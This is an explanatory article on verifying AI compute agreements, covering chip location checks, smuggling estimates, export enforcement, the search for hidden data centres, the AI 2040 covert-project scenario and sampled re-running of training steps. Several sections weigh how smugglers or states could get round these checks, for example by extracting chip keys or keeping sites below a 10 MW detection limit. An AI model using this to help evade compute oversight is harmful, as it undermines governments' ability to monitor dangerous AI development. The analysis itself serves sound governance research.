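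A chip that doesn't reply after installation may have been smuggled, or it may be offline because of repairs, storage or a network fault. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have taken 1,000 that never reply. If 2% of the other 99,000 are offline for ordinary reasons in any month, that adds 1,980 silent chips, so only about a third of the silent chips are smuggled. If nine-tenths of those 1,980 are back online within three months, 198 remain, and about 83% of the chips still silent are smuggled. Waiting makes the evidence much better, but it also gives the smugglers' customers three months of use.

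Avellar suggests using signal delay as a first check and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, since AI can now generate convincing footage. If a chip has reached China, American officials are unlikely to see it again. They could still use the registry to identify the company that last took responsibility for it, and refuse to let that company buy more chips. Blocking purchases works better against an established distributor than against a shell company that has already disappeared.

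### Keys that must stay secret

The timing is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. Each chip therefore holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign its replies. The server sends a new random number each time, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because it would contain the wrong number. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the necessary key.

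Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on them in a treaty.

A tracking method that a hostile state could defeat may still stop ordinary smugglers if defeating it costs enough. One reported order of 2,400 H100s was worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. If every chip has its own key and extracting a key costs $5,000, faking locations would add 10% to the smuggler's costs, which might not be enough to deter anyone. If extracting a key costs $50,000, the smuggler's costs would double. If someone stole many keys at once from the manufacturer, the cost of faking each chip's location could be close to zero.

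### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on assumptions about undetected cases. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had forecast a 50% chance that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500. Their later estimate used reports by six news outlets and a search of Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips.

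Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that smuggled chips with the capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS work and estimated 452,000.

| Evidence | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
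| Hao Global case | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Customs and trade records found by C4ADS | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, 2023–2025 | Documents naming the chips |
| All cases listed by Epoch AI | About 282,000 H100-equivalents | Mostly unproven allegations |
| CNAS estimate for 2024 | About 140,000 chips | Inference from reports and listings |
| ChinaTalk estimate to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | Extrapolation from the CNAS estimate |
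| Epoch AI estimate to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Inference from cases and market reports |

Two alleged cases make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch's list. One is Megaspeed, with about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The other, with about 141,000, involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors claim that most of the servers went to China, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there.

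To estimate total smuggling from the alleged cases, Epoch had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light. It used a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

Epoch made a separate estimate of about 700,000 from the number of sellers in China and the size of their orders, compared with about 530,000 from the diversion cases. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because they use some of the same reports.

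Public records show much less. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found the shipments in the table and, separately, 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS (2026) considers these figures almost certainly too low because they cover only chips named in the available documents.

Nvidia disputes that chip diversion is a large problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In October 2026 the company called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch's figures are hard to reconcile with this, because the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself.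 But most of the case evidence would be lost if the Megaspeed and Supermicro allegations both failed in court.

### Prosecutors and six export officers

The Justice Department has brought larger cases as the trade has grown. In November 2025 it announced charges over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, Asianet Newsable reported.

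BIS can conduct end-use checks, sending officials to foreign buyers to confirm that the goods are there and see how they are used. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. If each could visit 100 buyers a year, they would make 600 visits, spread across chips and the many other goods that BIS controls. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly also limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

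A single check shows only where chips are on that day. The $120 million order mentioned above was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch includes it in its list of diverted chips.

BIS had a budget of $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar thinks this would not fully close the gap. She favours methods that private companies can carry out, including audits by independent auditors accredited by BIS.

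The law also gives exporters little reason to investigate their customers, because what they learn could make a later sale a crime. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that did not know they were violating the rules.

Officials may take a long time to act even when they suspect a violation. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, about a year after the handover, it added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.

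### Rewards for informants

People in the chip trade may know things that landmark servers can't detect, such as who really owns a distributor. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would let informants receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to successful enforcement, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of enactment and start a formal investigation within 60 days of finding a report credible. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports.

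Grunewald and Fist estimate that several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. An informant would receive at least $20 million to $60 million from a penalty of that size. They point to a similar programme for securities fraud, which has helped the US government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

Such rewards avoid the cost of good detection tools, one problem with the bounties in the model by Bova and colleagues. A warehouse clerk who sees a suspicious shipment already has the information. The scheme is weaker when the offender is a foreign shell company with no assets in the United States, because informants get no reward if nobody collects the fine. Informants in China would also risk retaliation, and an American law cannot protect them from it.

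The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but no vote in the House of Representatives had been reported by early December. Congressional leaders have agreed to include three other chip bills in the annual defence bill, but not this one.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act is one of those three. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the defence bill. The Act will become law only if the defence bill passes and the president signs it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

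The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. The department's choice matters because signals, unlike company statements, give officials evidence that does not rest on the company's word alone. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also found signals to be the cheapest of the three options.

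In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

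Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

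Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small share of the world's stock. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of that stock, so the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if every tracked chip were a B200, a newer model worth about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would be only about 1% of the total. Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalty for providers that refuse to comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

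### Security, cost and trust

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have neither kill switches, which disable them remotely, nor backdoors, which give outsiders hidden access. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Supporters of tracking reply that a chip can sign a message without revealing its data or letting anybody switch it off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes is weaker and says only that nobody may read the act as requiring them.

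In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) warned that a tracking system could attract attackers and expose sensitive sites. Using signal delay limits the exposure of sites because it gives only a rough location, but a registry of exact addresses would need strong protection. Hoefer also argued that users could easily reroute location signals. This is a good objection to systems that rely on internet addresses, but rerouting a timed signal increases its delay.

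The direct costs appear small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that supports location verification, estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that each of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $25,000 a year, according to Transformer. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year. These estimates leave out the time honest companies would spend explaining silent chips, which was one of Hoefer's main concerns. If 2% of a million chips were silent each month and each took an hour to explain, owners would spend 240,000 hours a year on explanations.

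The act would allow 180 days for implementation. Critics call this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. IAPS estimates that a software update using the existing keys could be ready in as little as six months. An update would not help track chips that have already been smuggled, because their owners have no reason to install it.

Foreign buyers' distrust is harder to solve with engineering. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and buyers elsewhere may not want hardware that responds to an American server. If enough of them chose Huawei instead, the United States would lose sales and information. Huawei's chips lag in quality and quantity, which limits this risk for now.

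Buyers also have reason to expect further controls. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they operate. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow chips in restricted places. A promise that today's software only reports a chip's location may not reassure a foreign government buying equipment for the next five years.

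American policy has also changed direction more than once. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that tracking makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, about three times as many as Epoch thinks smugglers moved in all of 2025. But none of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

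### Chips that stay where they should

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country. A chip in Malaysia might pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses it to train a model. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out this kind of access, which American rules generally permitted when Epoch published the estimate in April 2026. Hoefer concluded that authorities should pay more attention to who uses chips than to where they are.

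The US government has begun to regulate remote access to restricted chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of these chips in overseas data centres. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, also has provisions against remote access. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clear legal authority to regulate such access.

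These rules depend on cloud companies knowing their customers, but a front company can rent chips as well as buy them. Avellar recommends automated searches of corporate records to uncover hidden owners, but she describes this as a way to screen customers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards.

Supporters of tracking can answer that rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones. A cloud company that discovers a forbidden customer can cut it off the same day, while a chip in a Chinese data centre is out of reach. If tracking made smuggling more expensive and pushed Chinese developers towards rented chips, the United States would have more chances to notice and stop them, provided cloud companies were willing to look for forbidden customers.

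## Can a hidden data centre be found, and how far could a secret project get?

Chips that disappear from a registry are useful only in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. A government that has lost track of the chips can look for the building instead. It can tolerate missing some small sites if their owners cannot do much with them, so it needs to know the smallest site it can find and what somebody could compute at a smaller one.

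### Where to look

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected country: whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence, and images from satellites and aircraft. The researchers group these under national technical means, an arms-control term for monitoring with a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. Three more require the country to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The remaining two use the chips themselves, which could report their location or a forbidden use.

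Inspectors cannot visit a site they do not know about, and chips outside a registry may report nothing. Searching for hidden sites therefore relies mainly on the methods that need no permission and on public documents such as building permits.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, substations, generators, construction work | How many chips are inside, and of what type |
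| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Whether the load comes from computing |
| Permits | Planned power supply, generators and floor area | Whether the owner built what the permit describes |
| Sales, customs and bank records | How many chips a buyer received | Where the chips are now |
| Employees, contractors, neighbours and spies | Who owns the site and what it is for | Whether the source is right |

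A government can find a hidden data centre much more easily on its own territory than abroad, because it can order power companies to hand over meter readings and get warrants to search suspected sites. Abroad, it has to rely on satellites, spies, and whatever records it can buy or steal.

Electricity data can show how much computing a building could have done. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts (MW) need about 29 days and 7,000 megawatt-hours for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A building that used a tenth of that electricity cannot have completed the run on the same chips. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated.

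### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two large sites whose locations were already public. One is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024. Khazna said work had begun, and a free satellite image from the previous day showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

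Later claims were less accurate. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August, so the claim was wrong unless the company meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

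The AI company xAI runs about 200,000 chips at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Analysts can count the cooling units outside and estimate how much heat they remove, which is roughly the power the site uses. For Colossus, this method gives 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published capacity of 300 MW. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish Colossus from a 20 MW site, but not to determine whether it complies with a 250 MW limit.

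Images also exposed a violation at Colossus. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. Residents complained, and the company began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a satellite could also have revealed the extra turbines.

In both cases, the analysts knew where to look. The federation considers ordinary satellite photographs "not well suited" to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look like other industrial buildings. Its methods are meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller data centres may occupy existing offices or factories and have none of the distinctive features.

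Searching a whole country also costs money. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering a country of 500,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $7.5 million, and sharper images cost many times more. A large state can afford that, or use its own satellites, but somebody then has to interpret the images. Heat sensors may help with the search. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, which the federation expects to be enough to show the heat from buildings and equipment.

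### Twenty million chips

Another approach is to count the world's AI chips and trace who has them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses two counts by Epoch AI. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, gave the locations of about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (15%). Its separate study of ownership traced 15.7 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them.

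Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% figure is not a detection rate. A government with access to tax, customs and utility records should do much better. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

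Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a particular company, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A real hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, since the missing chips are unlikely to belong to one owner.

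Sales records also become outdated when chips change hands. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The records would list most of these under their first buyer, so a chip with a recorded owner may still be unaccounted for.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory studied how small a data centre can be before each detection method stops working. They concluded that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) if the owners are not trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

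Cooling equipment can reveal a hidden data centre. A 10 MW data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers that use water. This equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW and is rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An analyst who sees a large array of towers beside a small building has good reason to investigate.

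A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW, and air-cooled chillers like those used in hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices are enough to cool it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these pictures also show only the outside of a site, and a hostile state can keep aircraft out of its airspace.

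Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Investigators could check a list of that length, although they would also have to consider smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which use power just as steadily. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of other business customers with similar loads.

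How much the limit matters depends on what a smaller site can do. The table again assumes that each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
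| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same equipment on a larger scale | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI rules, four of which would limit the computation used in a training run. Two would forbid runs above 10^27 FLOP, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. Satellites could help considerably to enforce a limit of 10^27, because a site too small to find would need at least eight years to exceed it. They would be little help with a limit of 10^24, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month.

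### Four missed sites

The 10 MW limit is based on very little data from a single open-source project, a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A program that finds half of all such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be closer to 4 MW. The perfect detection rate above 10 MW would be equally weak evidence that large sites are always found if it came from only a few sites. A program that finds three-quarters of large sites would find ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

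Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number depends on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit may also be too optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI, whose analysts do this work by hand, both express doubts about finding sites several times larger. The federation describes automated detection across many sites as still mainly conceptual. Recognising a data centre in a prepared sample is also easier than searching a country, where the program would have to check millions of other buildings and could mistake many for data centres.

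The detection limit is measured in megawatts, so the amount of computing that fits below it will grow as chips become more efficient. If a new chip does twice as much computing with the same power, a 10 MW site holds the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and looks the same from above.

### Sites whose owners hide them

All these estimates assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. If the owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They do not estimate how often such an attempt would fail, and they describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated. The strongest public claim about detection therefore does not cover the owners an authority worries about most, those who are hiding their sites.

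The search becomes easier if the authority controls the supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: supervising known sites, ensuring new chips go only to those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. If the authority tracks every new chip, it only has to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins, because the secret stock cannot grow afterwards. They still expect the search to fail first as rules cover smaller amounts of compute, since the other two tasks deal with chips the authority already knows about.

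### Two sites among 10,000 buildings

Most alarms are false when violations are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, and hidden sites may be rarer still. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to hold a forbidden data centre, and two of them do. Suppose also that a satellite survey flags 90% of hidden sites and 1% of other buildings. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two hidden sites and about 100 other buildings, so only 1.8% of the flags are correct. An inspectorate that can make 20 visits a year would need about five years to check every flagged building.

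A second check would make the flags much more accurate if it is independent of the first. Suppose officials examine the electricity records of the 102 flagged buildings, with the same error rates. On average, they would flag 1.62 hidden sites (90% of those in the group) and one innocent building (1%). About 62% of these flags would be correct, and inspectors making 20 visits a year could check them all in about seven weeks.

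The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds. Before the search, the odds that a building is hiding a data centre are 2 to 9,998. Each independent check that flags the building multiplies these odds by d/f, the detection probability divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 90 in the example. After k checks, the odds are

(2 / 9,998) × (d/f)^k

The odds that a flagged building is a hidden data centre are 0.018 to 1 after one check, 1.62 to 1 after two and 146 to 1 after three, so more than 99% of the buildings flagged by all three checks would be hidden data centres. But a building stays on the list only if every check flags it, so the chance of finding any one hidden site falls from 90% with one check to 81% with two and 73% with three.

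Smaller data centres can be hidden in more buildings. If a million buildings could hold the forbidden data centres, the same survey would produce 10,000 false flags. The second check would reduce these to 100, but only 1.6% of the remaining flags would be correct.

### Why a second check helps less in practice

Visual detection and power monitoring are not fully independent, though Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as if they were. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which its cooling equipment must remove. The same is true of other buildings with heavy machinery. A satellite analyst might mistake a cold-storage warehouse for a data centre because of its chillers, and the warehouse is likely to have high, steady electricity use as well.

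If 30% of the innocent buildings flagged by the survey also looked suspicious in the electricity records, instead of 1%, about 30 false flags would remain and only 5% of the flags would be correct. That is still better than 1.8%, but far below 62%.

Searches based on cooling and searches based on electricity use tend to miss the same sites. A small data centre has modest needs for both, and an owner who has tried to deceive one method has probably thought about the other. An authority gains more from a source that fails for different reasons, such as a delivery record or a person who has been inside.

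### People who know

An employee may know what a building is for even if nothing outside reveals it. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, secure channels and payments for people who report hidden sites. They cite a 2016 American case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the three received $83 million.

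The chance of a leak rises with the number of people involved. If each person has a 0.2% chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, a project with 50 people has about a 10% chance of a leak that year (1 − 0.998^50), and one with 500 people has about a 63% chance. The 0.2% figure is only illustrative, and a secretive state would choose its staff for loyalty. But a larger site needs more builders, engineers and suppliers, so human sources are most likely to expose the largest projects, as satellites are.

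A state can also prevent its employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview AI staff in person. This requires the state's consent, and inspectors can interview only the people they know about.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI may make human sources more valuable. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise. The article covers espionage in general, but for hidden data centres the danger would be false leads, since every fabricated report or image adds to the list of buildings inspectors have to check.

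### What a secret project could do with its chips

A government that expects to miss some chips has to estimate how much harm their owner could do. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, modelled this in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to move AI chips into data centres that both can monitor and to slow AI development, so that nobody builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

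In the scenario described in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two governments search for existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors and speaks only for himself. The listed authors estimate that this search would find 98.5% of chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of their case, similarly says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

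The 98.5% estimate assumes far better information than the public has today. Epoch has traced 78% of chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5% to remain unexplained even after further work. Smuggled chips alone may make up 3% of the world's stock, so investigators would have to find at least half of them to reach 98.5%. That is possible if the smuggled chips are in ordinary Chinese data centres and China declares them, but much less likely if China wants to hide them.

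A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. The supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and a competent American effort to stop it. In the scenario, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate at about the time of publication was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the project would be discovered later.

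In the branch of the scenario with a secret project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the legal projects have about 200 times as much compute for research. The scenario assumes that compute is a key driver of progress, so the secret project is expected to advance slowly. According to Alexander, the scenario's calculations show that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

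### A decade in which to find it

Slow progress gives investigators more time to find a secret project. If they have a chance p of discovering it in any one year, and it needs T years, its chance of finishing undiscovered is (1 − p)^T. With p at 20%, a project that needs ten years has an 11% chance of finishing in secret, and one that needs three years has a 51% chance. The 20% figure is invented for the example, but whatever the value of p, speeding up a project makes it less likely to be caught before it finishes.

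In the scenario, governments become very confident only by 2040 that no secret project exists, partly because of technology that does not exist yet, including reliable lie detectors. The authors think it very likely that somebody would discover a project of this size even without such technology, but they are less sure of this and do not claim that discovery would be quick. They say that their team members had different intuitions about covert projects, that substantial uncertainty remains and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

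A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents is small compared with its rivals but still large in absolute terms. At 40% of peak speed, it performs 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in California, in about six days. The comparison with 200 million chips is the right one if the main danger is that one country overpowers the others, but a secret project could be dangerous without matching its rivals if its AI system helps someone design a pathogen.

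Even a small share of the world's compute may not be a safe amount. One reader illustrated this with an estimate that simulating a human brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about what one H100 chip can do. On that estimate, 1.5 million such chips could run more than a million simulated minds, though the estimate is uncertain and nobody knows how to build such a simulation.

### Better algorithms, fewer chips

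The objection that readers of the scenario pressed hardest is about algorithms. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project could read about every advance. One critic wrote in the discussion of *AI 2040* that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Restrictions on giant data centres would then fail, so the critic wanted governments to restrict the spread of the research itself.

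Plan A accepts that algorithms would reach a secret project and that nobody could take them back. It therefore aims to make progress depend on chips instead. The two countries slow research on new algorithms and increase the amount of compute, which a secret project cannot copy. In a comment supporting this approach, another reader argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale, so it would be of limited use to a project with few chips. He gave no source for the number.

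This answer depends on how much governments can slow down research. A critic who sympathised with the plan doubted that they could slow it by more than a factor of two. He imagined academics telling an overstretched American agency that an Indian model had become subtly smarter, and rival companies copying the technique before officials had worked out what had changed. He argued that governments are better at controlling physical objects, such as chips and factories.

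If a new algorithm makes training ten times as efficient, a secret project with 500,000 chips can do what previously took 5 million. Its legal rivals benefit equally, so it is still far behind them, but it comes closer to any given level of dangerous capability.

### Would destroying the factories be safer?

The same critic proposed that the United States and China should destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines. A secret project could then never replace its hardware, and he believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. He also thought there was a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover such a project, and he expected the other powers to bomb it.

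The 70% figure is a guess that isn't based on a model. The point about wear is more useful, because the chips may not last through a project that needs more than ten years. If 13% of them fail each year, half would be left after five years and a quarter after ten, so the project would slow down just as it was supposed to be catching up. The estimate of more than a decade may then be too short, unless the project can obtain spare chips.

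One of the authors replied that the critic's plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a small secret project more dangerous. A project with 100,000 chips would have 0.05% of the compute in the Plan A scenario and little strategic advantage, but it might have the most powerful computers anywhere in a world that had destroyed its chip industry. It could also improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold while negotiations over a safe restart continued.

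The critic thought Plan A had the greater weakness. Under Plan A, a secret project that built a smarter AI would find huge legal data centres, robots and drones already in place, and might need to seize only a few percent of them. Without such infrastructure, the project would have to build its own factories and armies, which other countries would probably notice. The author did not think the answer was obvious.

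## Can an inspector tell what known chips are computing?

A developer that cannot hide a data centre may still misuse one that inspectors know about, for instance by training a new model where it is only allowed to run finished ones. Inspectors could detect this by reading everything on the machines, but that would expose the operator's models, code and customer data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use small samples, fingerprints and physical traces to check what chips did.

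### Repeating parts of a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that later researchers have built on. The authority monitors the supply of chips so that it knows which ones to inspect. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, periodically saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The chip can store this snapshot as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, so the model stays with the developer.

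The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular points in the run. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their weight fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer has to show which run produced the weights, and at what point. If the weights don't match any declared run, that is evidence of an undeclared run.

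A developer could invent a transcript, so inspectors check parts of it. They take the weights from one point in the run, repeat the declared training steps on machines they trust, and check whether they get the next set of weights in the transcript. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten of them takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 29 days on 1,000 H100s. If the transcript passes these checks, inspectors can add up the operations it describes and compare the total with the legal threshold.

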